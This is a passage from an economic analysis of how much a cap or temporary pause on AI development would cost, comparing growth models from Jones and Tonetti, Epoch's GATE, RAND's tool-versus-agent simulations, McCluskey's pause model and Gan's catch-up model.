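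Ideas also get harder to find. With the values that Jones and Tonetti take from the literature, a one-time speed-up of all research by a factor of 1.67 would eventually make the stock of ideas about 19 percent larger, and growth would return to its old rate. To keep growth rising, AI has to keep taking over more of the research process. The tiny effect on research by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' model is consistent with gains that build up slowly.

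There is still little evidence on which of these views is closer to the truth. AI Frontiers pointed out in May 2026 that AI had cut some protein-structure problems from months to hours, while patents per researcher and the time to approve a drug had hardly changed. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't settle the question, because a proof doesn't require a laboratory or patients. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether research output begins to rise with computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

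Jones and Tonetti simulated the whole loop twice, with AI automating tasks in both production and research:

- In the version that continues the history of American private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Growth eventually heads for 19 percent a year, but extremely slowly.
- In the version where machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, meaning that the model breaks down, unless some essential tasks always need people.

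Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes. A cap that prevented the acceleration would lower income in 2060 by about 12 percent relative to the slower version. But that assumes ordinary automation would continue and keep growth at 2 percent. If the cap also stopped the automation that produces today's growth, the loss would be much larger.

In the slower version, the path on which people always keep 3 percent of the tasks is indistinguishable for the next 75 years from the path on which machines take over everything. If that version is right, a cap that banned only the last stage of automation would cost almost nothing this century, whereas in the faster version the same cap would be expensive by the 2050s.

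Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the paper a good illustration of why the two camps fail to convince each other. Economists see weak links as serious constraints, while AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years. Weak links alone don't determine which camp is right, because the faster version of the model has the same elasticity and still ends in an explosion.

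### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* treats AI as labour and also models in detail what it costs to make AI more capable. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms. The compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running it determines how many AI workers there are. Those workers produce output together with people and other capital, and the economy invests part of that output in more compute.

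Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. The bottleneck formula shows how such growth rates arise. *GATE*'s default settings let displaced workers move freely, and at its elasticity of 0.61, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output about 2.5-fold. Reaching that level in five years requires growth of about 20 percent a year, before allowing for the time needed to build other capital.

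In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They then made it harder for AI to raise growth by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. Under these assumptions, growth was still 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

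In the model's default run, the best amount for the world to have invested in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and if full automation would capture much of that, it is worth spending a great deal to reach it sooner. Actual spending was far lower. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital expenditure by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, about one sixty-fifth as much.

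Potlogea and Ho write that the model is for qualitative insight, and they don't defend the $25 trillion as a forecast. They also write that it isn't entirely clear to them why the gap is so large. Letting developers capture less of the value of their research barely changed the figure, and adding investor uncertainty lowered it only to around 15 percent of world output. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, that robots may be costly to build, or that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. According to Cunningham, Ege Erdil, who led the work on *GATE*, has said he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

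Besides being optimistic, *GATE* provides the wrong baseline for estimating the cost of a cap. It solves for what an ideal planner would do to maximise the present value of consumption, but a cap should be compared with what companies and governments would have done without it. In 2025 they invested a small fraction of the planner's amount, so a loss measured from the planner's path includes growth that nobody was going to finance.

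*GATE* also leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI and the difference between office work and manual work, which takes robots to automate. Both omissions exaggerate the near-term cost of a cap. In the other direction, it leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI and rules out AI that improves its own software very rapidly without more chips. If you simulated a cap in *GATE*, growth under the cap would tend to fade, partly because the model has no other source of growth. The percentage gap between the capped and uncapped paths is therefore safer to use than the growth rate under the cap.

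### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Knowing why the forecasts differ would help narrow the range. Cunningham compared the published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists with low forecasts are imagining much weaker AI than people with high ones, and the two groups disagree less about how fast firms adopt AI or how well it substitutes for human work.

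Karger and colleagues tested the idea on their survey data and reached the opposite conclusion. They had each economist's low, middle and high growth forecasts, both for the rapid scenario and with no scenario assumed. They fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers, then split the total variance in forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
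|---|---|---|
| Growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which level of AI arrives | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for over 50 times as much variance as disagreement about which level will arrive. The results for the late 2040s are similar, with the first accounting for 19.4 percent of the variance and the second for 0.3 percent.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may picture different AI under the same scenario, and that difference appears in the table as disagreement about effects. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress appear to agree about capability. Judging from the median forecasts and the spread of probabilities, this would probably move only about 2 of the 16.1 points.

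A larger problem with applying the result elsewhere is that the 0.3 percent depends on who answered. The economists disagreed considerably about capability, with the middle half giving the rapid scenario a 7 to 20 percent chance. This disagreement hardly affected their growth forecasts because they expected rapid progress to add only about a percentage point of growth. Moving from 7 to 20 percent therefore changes the forecast by about 0.1 points. For someone who expects 30 percent growth after rapid progress, the same move changes it by nearly 4 points. Among people who believe *GATE*, disagreement about capability would look very important.

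Cunningham and Karger's group can therefore both be right, because Cunningham compared published forecasts of very different technologies, while the survey held the technology roughly fixed. But the survey also shows that the two camps would still disagree about growth if they agreed about AI. The median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, whereas growth in *GATE* passes 30 percent at that level of capability. Some of that gap arises because the economists allowed for slow adoption and *GATE* does not. Verschuere and Cameron, writing in ProMarket, also blame the habit of estimating growth, jobs and prices separately, with no common framework to reconcile them.

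If Cunningham is right about the source of the disagreement, the way to estimate the cost of a cap is to forecast what AI would have been able to do without it. Under the formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move, a cap that holds AI to 10 percent of tasks costs 11 percent of output if AI would otherwise have reached 15 percent of tasks. The cost rises to 40 percent of output if AI would have reached 30 percent of tasks, and to 80 percent of output if it would have reached 60 percent. Evidence about the pace of AI progress would narrow that range, and the estimate would need updating whenever AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

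If Karger and colleagues are right, most of the range would remain even with better capability forecasts. If two people agree that the cap holds AI to 10 percent of tasks instead of 30, one could still estimate the loss at 10 percent and the other at 47 percent, depending on what they assume about the elasticity and whether workers move. Narrowing that range takes evidence about how displaced workers fare and which tasks are bottlenecks for the others. An estimate should therefore give the loss under several growth models for the same cap. Each loss needs its own wide margin of error, since most of the variance in the survey came from economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

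## The cost of a permanent cap: RAND's comparison of tool and agent economies

Sytsma's October 2025 RAND report applies a growth model directly to a permanent cap. It simulates two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI may only assist people, while in Agent World it may also replace them and copy itself. In a typical run, GDP in 2045 is about 40 percent lower in Tool World than in Agent World. The average gap is much larger because growth explodes in a few runs.

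This cap restricts AI's role but lets assistants keep improving. In one respect it is stricter than a freeze at today's level, because companies already run AI agents that finish software tasks on their own, and enforcing Tool World now would mean withdrawing some of those systems. Part of the cost would then be a loss of some of D, the value of existing capabilities.

### The production and research equations

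In Tool World, output depends on capital, people and technology:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Y is output, K is machines and buildings, H is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology. Agent World adds AI workers to the human ones:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωM))^0.65

M is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people each one can replace. If agents did as much work as the whole human workforce, output would rise by 57 percent with the same capital, because 2^0.65 is 1.57.

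Agents run on computing hardware. With C as the stock of hardware and χ as the number of agents each unit supports,

M = χC

The economy spends a fixed share of its output on hardware every year. Hardware loses 15 percent of its value a year, and its price also falls by 15 percent a year, so by 2045 it would be at about 4 percent of its 2025 level. Starting in a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper, which represents agents building and improving other agents.

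Once agents do most of the work, a richer economy can buy more workers as well as more machines, so its growth accelerates in a way that Tool World's can't.

Research determines how fast technology improves:

growth rate of A = λ × R × A^(−φ)

R is research effort, and λ is a constant that makes productivity growth start at the observed 0.9 percent a year. φ is 0.45 and represents ideas getting harder to find. When the level of technology doubles, the same research effort produces 27 percent less growth. (Sytsma prints the exponent without the minus sign but describes a positive φ as making ideas harder to find.)

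Research effort differs between the two worlds. With H_R for human researchers and M_R for AI researchers,

Tool World: R = (1 + ψ_tool) × H_R

Agent World: R = H_R + ψ_agent × M_R

In Tool World, both M and M_R are zero. AI contributes only through ψ_tool, the extra research that people get done with its help, so in these equations output doesn't rise when a lawyer uses AI to draft contracts faster.

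### Which inputs are speculative

Sytsma grades each input by how much evidence supports it. Nine of them vary between simulations.

| Input | Range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP invested | 20–30% | Well-established |
| Extra research per person with AI tools (ψ_tool) | 10–90% | Weakly grounded |
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3–10% | Weakly grounded |
| Work done by one agent, relative to a person (ω) | 1–10 | Highly speculative |
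| Research done by one agent, relative to a person (ψ_agent) | 1–20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of hardware (χ) | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| First year agents can copy themselves | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of χ to cheaper hardware | 0.1–1.0 | Pure speculation |
| Change in φ as AI takes over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

The six inputs in the two lowest grades all describe agents, so Agent World's path is mostly guesswork, while Tool World's is fairly firm. The upper limit for ω, for example, is based on an agent that works around the clock, about four times a person's hours, at roughly twice a person's speed or a little more. The 10 percent limit on hardware spending is comparable to a wartime effort.

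The last row matters because a shift of 0.01 in φ can change the growth gap between the two worlds by nearly 1 percentage point a year near the middle of the range and by up to 3 points towards the ends. Nobody has data on how a research workforce made up mostly of AI would affect φ.

Sytsma's range for χ seems pessimistic about agents compared with the estimate he starts from, which is that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A machine of that speed does one petaFLOP-day of computing in 24 hours, or about a quarter of that in a person's working hours. But the range assumes that an agent at first needs between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days. Even the most efficient agents therefore start by using about 400 times as much computing as the brain estimate, although the gap narrows after takeoff as χ rises.

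Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations. Each drew a value for every uncertain input, using a sampling method that covers the ranges evenly, then ran both worlds from the same starting point.

### The growth results

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

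In the results table, GDP in 2045 is on average 3.55 times as large in Agent World as in Tool World. The prose gives less consistent figures, and Sytsma's summary on RAND's website gives both 3.6 times and "nearly four times".

In the typical run, the economy grows 4.6 percent a year, which after 20 years makes it only about 1.65 times as large as it would be with 2.0 percent growth. A cap would then lower GDP in 2045 by 40 percent, whereas a ratio of 3.55 implies a loss of 72 percent.

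The mean is so high because growth compounds, which in some runs puts Agent World's GDP several orders of magnitude above Tool World's. If 99 of every 100 runs had a ratio of 1.65, a single run at about 190 would raise the average to 3.55. The average therefore depends heavily on a few combinations of inputs that Sytsma himself thinks may be implausible. A loss of 40 percent is the better single figure, with a warning that the loss could be far larger.

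The median forecasts of the AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues imply about the same gap in 2050 between slow and rapid AI progress as the RAND model does. This is only weak support for the model, since many of those experts probably imagine AI workers in a similar way.

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2 percent of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. This is odd, because an economy where AI may do anything should never do worse than one where it may only assist. The likely reason is that the research equations for Agent World leave out the help that human researchers get from AI tools in Tool World, and agents don't make up for the loss if they are scarce and barely better than people. Putting that help back would slightly raise the estimated cost of the cap.

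Sytsma also tested which inputs best explain the growth gap. The most important was χ, the number of agents a unit of hardware supports, but the share of GDP spent on hardware and the research productivity of agents also mattered a lot. Better evidence on the cost of running an agent that can do a whole job would therefore narrow the estimate more than better evidence on savings rates or population growth.

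### What would make the cap worth its cost

Sytsma then asked how much Tool World's other benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth for a planner to choose it anyway. For each run, he added up output through 2045, discounted at 8 percent a year. He converted the 1,000 totals for each world into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a planner would value as highly as the uncertain one. The break-even boost *b* satisfies

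certainty equivalent of Tool World × (1 + *b*) = certainty equivalent of Agent World

The answer depends on the planner's risk aversion, γ. A higher γ means a more cautious planner.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Boost Tool World needs, in years of 2025 GDP | Same boost, as a share of Tool World's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 10% |

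The two columns are consistent because Tool World's discounted output over the whole period is about 12 times 2025 GDP. To justify the cap, a planner would have to value its other benefits at 10 to 23 percent of output every year, or at a single sum equal to 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP.

Cautious planners need a smaller boost because they give less weight to the runs in which agents make everyone enormously rich. Their caution applies only to the size of the economic gain. None of the simulations includes an AI disaster, so the table doesn't show how a cautious planner would weigh one.

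Sytsma calls the threshold "relatively modest", and it is surprisingly small compared with the gap in 2045, when Agent World's output exceeds Tool World's by, on average, about 3.8 times 2025 GDP. But the gains come late, since in most runs the two economies take 10 to 15 years to separate clearly. Discounting at 8 percent reduces a dollar in 2045 to 21 cents, and the 2045 gap to 0.8 times 2025 GDP.

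A lower discount rate would raise the threshold a good deal. If both economies grew steadily at their median rates, the discounted gap through 2045 would be about 5.5 times 2025 GDP at a 3 percent discount rate, compared with about 3.0 times at 8 percent, which is close to the top of Sytsma's range.

The count also stops in 2045, when the gap is at its widest. In a footnote, Sytsma lets the growth difference continue beyond that year, and the break-even range becomes 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. Even this may be too low for the fastest runs. The formula for valuing an endless stream of output gives a finite answer only if growth stays below the discount rate, and some runs have growth in double digits by the late 2030s. For a cap meant to be permanent, the wider range is more relevant than the one in the table, though nobody should put much trust in growth rates projected forever. (Sytsma's separate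 estimate that a one-year delay to takeoff costs about 60 percent of a year's GDP applies to a pause.)

### Tool World gets very little from AI

After 20 years of AI assistance, RAND's Tool World is only 3 percent richer than an economy with no AI. Several estimates of the gains from existing AI systems alone are higher. Anthropic estimates 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for a decade, or 6 to 8 percent in total, after deducting failed tasks and allowing for bottlenecks within jobs. Its earlier estimate, without those adjustments, was almost 20 percent.

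Sytsma's result is low mainly because AI tools help only researchers, who make up 0.5 percent of the workforce at the start. But even the research equation seems to imply more than 3 percent. If tools raised research output by 50 percent (the middle of the range) from 2025, Tool World would be about 8 percent richer by 2045. The way Sytsma sets λ may explain some of the difference, since the initial 0.9 percent growth rate already includes whatever help AI was giving researchers in 2025.

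Some respectable forecasts are low too. The US Congressional Budget Office's growth forecast for 2026 to 2036 includes only a 0.1 percentage point productivity boost from AI, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Tool World's extra growth is about 0.2 points a year. So 3 percent is a defensible forecast of slow adoption, but a poor estimate of what AI tools could do over 20 years.

If the comparison underestimates how much Tool World gains from AI, it overestimates the cost of the cap. For example, if Tool World were 20 percent richer than the no-AI economy in 2045 and Agent World stayed the same, the loss in a typical run would fall from 40 percent to about 29 percent.

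The effect on the break-even test is larger, because gains from existing tools come early. A 20 percent gain that builds up over ten years and then lasts would be worth more than the gain already in Tool World, by about 1.4 times 2025 GDP. That difference covers the entire boost that the most cautious planner requires and half the boost that the least cautious planner requires. With a 7 percent gain, the difference is only about 0.4 times GDP. Both figures are upper limits on the correction, since people in Agent World would use the same tools and get some of the gain too.

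### Agents that can replace anyone

Every simulation assumes that, starting in 2025, agents can do any job at least as well as an average worker. Sytsma concedes that existing systems may fall short of that, and at the end of 2026 AI still can't do most manual jobs. The simulations vary the number of agents and their productivity, but none considers that they might arrive late or never. If there were only an even chance of getting such agents without the cap, the expected loss would be roughly half as large.

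The model also treats people and agents as perfect substitutes. With enough agents, output can keep growing even if the population stays the same, and no task has to wait for a human. This assumption raises the estimated cost of the cap, possibly by a lot. Sytsma points to studies in which people and current AI complement each other, and says growth in Agent World would probably be significantly lower if that remained true.

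With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the bottleneck formula implies that output reaches 1.65 times its starting level, the typical RAND result, only if AI does 69 percent of all tasks at no cost. To reach 3.55 times, the average result, AI has to do 95 percent. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the shares fall to 30 and 59 percent. The typical result is therefore possible with bottlenecks if workers can change jobs easily, but the average result requires AI to do most tasks even then.

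### Safety, displaced workers and the price of hardware

In Agent World, engineers have already made AI safe. The model includes no large accidents, forced shutdowns, or costs for keeping agents under control. Each would reduce the output lost to a cap, so leaving them out makes the cap look more expensive. Sytsma also counts everything the agents produce as a benefit to people, which might not hold if the agents' interests diverged from ours.

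Another upward bias comes from leaving out unemployment, retraining and political backlash. The model assumes that people whose jobs disappear find other useful work or enjoy the free time. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, however, unemployment takes away about a quarter of the GDP gain.

The model has no separate limit on electricity, even though some simulations have thousands of times as many agents as people. Sytsma cites a projection that AI data centres worldwide could need 327 gigawatts by 2030. If each agent needed one chip drawing a kilowatt, a billion agents would use about three times that. Physical limits matter most in the simulations with the fastest growth, so limits on power would reduce the mean more than the median.

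As in Korinek and colleagues' model, lost GDP overstates what people would give up, because part of that GDP would have gone to investment. Agent World spends up to 10 percent of its output on computing hardware, and about 5 percent in the middle of the range.

Other assumptions lead Sytsma to underestimate the cost of the cap. He assumes hardware prices fall by 15 percent a year, although one of the studies he cites implies about 24 percent. He also assumes slow software progress. With the strongest response in the range, a unit of hardware supports about 26 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that smaller models and better software are currently making a given level of AI performance about 12 times cheaper every year. That pace can't continue for long, but a few more years of it would exceed all the improvement the model allows for over two decades.

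The model also has only one economy, so it can't show what would happen if one country adopted a cap and others didn't.

### Two boundary cases

Sytsma's main defence is that the two worlds are boundary cases, not predictions. He chose perfect substitution to put a strong upper bound on what agents could add, and he expects actual growth to fall between the two extremes. This is a good answer to the complaint that Agent World is too optimistic, but it also means that the gap between the worlds shouldn't be used as the expected cost of a cap, because it compares a nearly ideal future for agents with a very poor one for tools. The gap isn't a strict maximum either, since cheaper hardware or faster software could widen it.

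The simulations suggest that an economy with a mixture of tools and agents would miss most of the gain even without a cap. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they make up 90 percent or more, it grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045. Sytsma interprets this as a threshold in research, where AI researchers can overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas only if there are very many of them.

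Some of that pattern probably has a simpler cause. Runs with mostly AI researchers also have enormous numbers of agents producing goods, and these would raise growth even if research made no progress. Under either explanation, a cap that kept an economy with no agents from adding a few would cost little by 2045. Nearly all of the very large losses come from runs in which agents would have outnumbered people without a cap.

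## The cost of a temporary pause

A temporary pause leaves output below what it would have been without the pause. Unlike under a permanent cap, this gap stops widening when the pause ends, so most of the cost depends on whether the economy later closes it.

Suppose the economy would grow by 2 percent a year and a two-year pause takes one percentage point off that. GDP ends up 2 percent lower than it would have been. If the economy never makes up the difference, it loses 2 percent of GDP every year from then on. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of those losses is roughly

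2% ÷ (5% − 2%) = 67% of one year's GDP

The formula subtracts growth from the discount rate because the loss grows along with the economy. Allowing for the two years in which the shortfall builds up lowers the total loss to 65 percent of a year's GDP. If growth speeds up after the pause and closes the gap within three years, the total loss is about 5 percent. For the United States, these losses are about $20 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

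The next table shows the same calculation for other pauses, assuming each lowers growth by one percentage point a year. The losses are present values, given as a share of one year's GDP.

| Length of pause | Economy makes up nothing | Makes up half in three years | Makes up everything in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 year | 33% | 17% | 2% |
| 2 years | 65% | 35% | 5% |
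| 4 years | 126% | 69% | 13% |

Lengthening a pause from two years to four multiplies its cost by two or three, while full catch-up divides it by at least ten. A six-month pause with no catch-up therefore costs more than a four-year pause with full catch-up. The discount rate also matters much less if the economy catches up. With no catch-up, a two-year pause costs about two years' GDP at a discount rate of 3 percent and less than a third of a year's GDP at 8 percent. With full catch-up, the loss stays between 4 and 5 percent of a year's GDP.

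A pause could plausibly cost about one percentage point of GDP growth a year. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect growth to 2030 to be 1.3 points higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. In the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, freezing AI at its mid-2026 level lowers GDP by between 0.7 and 4.8 percent by 2030, or about 0.2 to 1.4 points a year. In their "extreme" scenario, the loss is several times larger. The shortfall would peak some time after the pause ends, because without the pause firms would still have been adopting the missing models at that point.

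The table's "nothing" column assumes that AI would otherwise have kept raising output without limit. If new capabilities would eventually add a total of 10 percent to GDP, a pause that delays them all by two years costs just under 20 percent of one year's GDP. This is true even if progress is no faster after the pause, because output still reaches the same level in the end.

When growth exceeds the discount rate, the present-value formula fails, and it's more useful to measure how much later the economy reaches each level of output. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei described the economic cost of caution as 9 percent growth instead of 10. Two years of that would leave the economy 1.8 percent smaller, a gap that takes about ten weeks to close at 10 percent annual growth but most of a year at 2 percent.

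### RAND's estimate of the value of a year

Sytsma also used his RAND model to estimate the value, as a share of 2025 GDP, of reaching takeoff (the point when agents can copy themselves) a year earlier.

| Discount rate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 70% | 590% |
| 8% | 20% | 60% | 380% |
| 12% | 20% | 40% | 230% |

Dividing the 60 percent by twelve gives 5 percent of GDP for each month, or about $1.4 trillion for the United States, but this is not the monthly cost of a pause.

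Sytsma took the path of output in each simulation of the agent economy. Starting just before takeoff, he replaced each year's output with the following year's:

value = discounted sum, to 2045, of (next year's output − this year's output)

This moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. In a typical run, the agent economy grows by 4.6 percent a year, and steady growth at that rate after a takeoff in 2028 reproduces the 60 percent almost exactly. The tool economy grows by 2.0 percent a year without any agents, so only the remaining 2.6 points depend on takeoff. Those 2.6 points account for about 34 percent of GDP, or roughly $800 billion a month. The same formula gives about 20 percent for the tool economy, which is as much as the agent economy's 5th percentile.

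The calculation also excludes catch-up, which raises the estimated cost. Sytsma shifted the model's finished paths instead of running it again with a later takeoff. In a rerun, the population would have kept growing and hardware would have kept getting cheaper during the delay, so the agents would have started from a stronger position. The sum also stops in 2045, which lowers the estimate by leaving out later costs of the delay.

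A one-year pause starting now would delay takeoff by a year only if takeoff would otherwise have come on schedule and depended on the work that the pause stopped. If agents of this kind would not arrive by 2045 even without a pause, pausing has no economic cost in this model.

Sytsma also compares the monthly figure with the value of having agents at all. In his results, a very cautious planner would give up agents until 2045 in return for benefits worth 1.2 times GDP, which is also the cost of a delay of about 24 months at 5 percent of GDP a month. The two amounts match only because the 1.2 figure gives little weight to runs with fast growth, while the 5 percent figure comes from the median run and includes ordinary growth. At the median growth rates, giving up agents until 2045 costs about 3 times GDP, compared with about 0.7 times GDP for a two-year delay.

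### McCluskey's model of a pause from 2028

McCluskey's pause model, published in May 2026, follows AI revenue year by year through a pause and up to 2040. McCluskey is a private investor with large holdings in chip companies. He built the model out of concern for those investments and to judge how much political opposition a pause would meet. He warns that the numbers depend on some fairly arbitrary assumptions, of which these matter most:

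- An international agency restricts AI development in 2028 and 2029, at roughly the level of the best systems released in 2026. Capabilities still improve, at a fifth of the speed.
- Spending on training falls by 90 percent. Some of the freed computing power goes to customers at lower prices.
- Robotics adds as much to the economy as it would have without the pause.
- After the pause, moderate regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate.
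- Without a pause, GDP growth would climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. McCluskey presents this mainly as what he thinks markets will believe in 2028, though he sees room for even faster growth.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | With a pause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion | – |
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $0.60 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
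| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion | $2.17 trillion |
| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $25.0 trillion |
| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | $26.0 trillion | $174.6 trillion |

Revenue falls by 2 percent in the first year of the pause and then grows by 33 percent in the second, while the restrictions are still in force. The diffusion of AI drives this growth, and cheaper computing contributes to it.

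McCluskey puts the present value of the lost revenue at $112 trillion. Only about $1.8 trillion of revenue is lost during the pause itself. Before discounting, the losses through 2040 total $543 trillion, more than half of it in 2039 and 2040. The $112 trillion therefore depends almost entirely on his assumptions about the years after the pause.

McCluskey assumes that in those years AI companies never catch up to where they would have been, and that they also grow more slowly than they would have otherwise. The next table shows the effect of each assumption separately by varying what happens from 2030 on. Its present values use a constant discount rate of about 18 percent, which reproduces his total.

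| After the pause | AI revenue in 2040 | Revenue lost, 2028–2040 | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth, as McCluskey assumes | $26 trillion | $543 trillion | $112 trillion |
| Same growth rates as without a pause | $101 trillion | $326 trillion | about $70 trillion |
| Full catch-up by 2033 | $201 trillion | $6 trillion | about $4 trillion |

Slower growth after the pause accounts for nearly two fifths of the present value of the cost, and the industry's failure to catch up accounts for most of the rest. If it caught up fully by 2033, the same two-year pause would cost about 4 percent as much.

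The dollar amounts are hard to take literally. AI revenue of $200 trillion in 2040 would be well above current world output, and is possible only with something like the 30 percent growth that McCluskey assumes. Revenue also differs from output, because it can count the same money twice, as when an AI company pays a cloud provider out of its sales, and because some of it replaces spending on other things.

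McCluskey's headline result is a fall in share prices. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops by 27.8 percent when the pause arrives, or about $20 trillion. A year later it is still 17.6 percent down. Part of the first drop is panic, since he expects investors to overreact briefly. Lower interest rates soften the fall, at about 7 percent in 2029 compared with 11 percent without a pause. He then changed one assumption at a time:

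| Assumption (low / middle / high) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to growth | −22.5% | −27.8% | −31.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training (25 / 50 / 80%) | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| Growth in available computing power (40% / 63% slowing to 40% / 80% a year) | −24.1% | −27.8% | −30.8% |
| Regulation after the pause (75 / 50 / 30% of unrestricted progress) | −24.5% | −27.8% | −30.3% |
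| Length of the pause (1 / 2 / 4 years) | −27.5% | −27.8% | −29.6% |
| Easy uses of AI still left (few / some / many) | −27.1% | −27.8% | −28.4% |

When he varied the first two assumptions together, the fall ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 percent.

A four-year pause lowers share prices by only 1.8 percentage points more than a two-year pause, and a one-year pause lowers them by nearly as much as either. Share prices depend on profits far into the future, and in this model those profits depend more on regulation in the 2030s than on when the pause ends. Dividing the 27.8 percent fall from a two-year pause by two therefore doesn't give the cost of a one-year pause. Most of the fall would probably happen even if the pause lasted a few months, as long as investors expected the same rules to follow.

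### How more chips speed up progress after a pause

Gan's model of an AI company also shows how catch-up could work after a pause. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, the company's computing power doubles every six months whether or not the company is doing research, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed.

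A company that pauses for the first 12 months comes back with four times the computing power. It works twice as fast as it would have at the start, covers the 18 months of progress in about 11, and finishes 5.2 months late. More than half of the lost year comes back. The general formula, with time in months, is

delay at the end = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γ × length of pause) − 1) × e^(−18γ)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. The faster computing power grows, the less of the delay remains. The next table applies the formula to Gan's growth rate and to three others.

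| Growth of computing power | Delay after a 12-month pause | Delay after a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1.63-fold a year (McCluskey, before it slows) | 8.6 months | 17.8 months |
| 3.1-fold a year (Korinek and McKelvey, recent US growth) | 6.0 months | 13.6 months |
| 4-fold a year (Gan) | 5.2 months | 12.5 months |

Under Gan's assumptions, a two-year pause leaves the company about one year behind. If output follows capability, this roughly matches the "half" column of the first table, where a two-year pause costs 35 percent of a year's GDP. With the slower growth that McCluskey assumes, the company makes up only about a quarter of the delay, and the cost is closer to 50 percent.

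The company can never recover more than 18 months, however long the pause lasts, because the whole stretch would have taken only that long. It recovers less time if the pause comes later, because less work is left to speed up. If the 12-month pause begins in month 10, the company finishes 8.5 months late instead of 5.2. Whenever the pause begins, customers get the first improvements after it almost 12 months late, even if the company later makes up much of the delay.

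Gan took the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project's judgments and assumed a rate of growth in computing power. His scenario also begins with AI that the group's median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. His weakest assumption about a pause is that companies would keep adding chips at the same pace throughout. They might if revenue from customers paid for the expansion. If investors stopped funding data centres, the first row of the table would be more accurate.

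Some pauses would deliberately prevent catch-up. The AI Futures Project worries that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Its plan for such an agreement therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". Destroying chips would prevent most of the catch-up, but it would also remove the computing power that runs existing AI for customers. The group also says that if governments agreed to a pause without preparing for it, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. The pause would then reduce D, the value of existing capabilities, from the first day.

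### Research during the pause and rules after it

Progress could also resume from a higher level if a pause allows some research to continue. In Gan's model, only the supply of chips and knowledge about safety improve during the pause. In McCluskey's, capabilities advance at a fifth of the normal speed, so a two-year pause still allows about five months of progress. Guthmann's version would allow fine-tuning and better harnesses. The AI Futures Project points out that even if companies had to spend all their computing power on outside customers, they might generate training data early and save it for later. The more of this work a policy allows, the sooner the next models appear after the pause ends.

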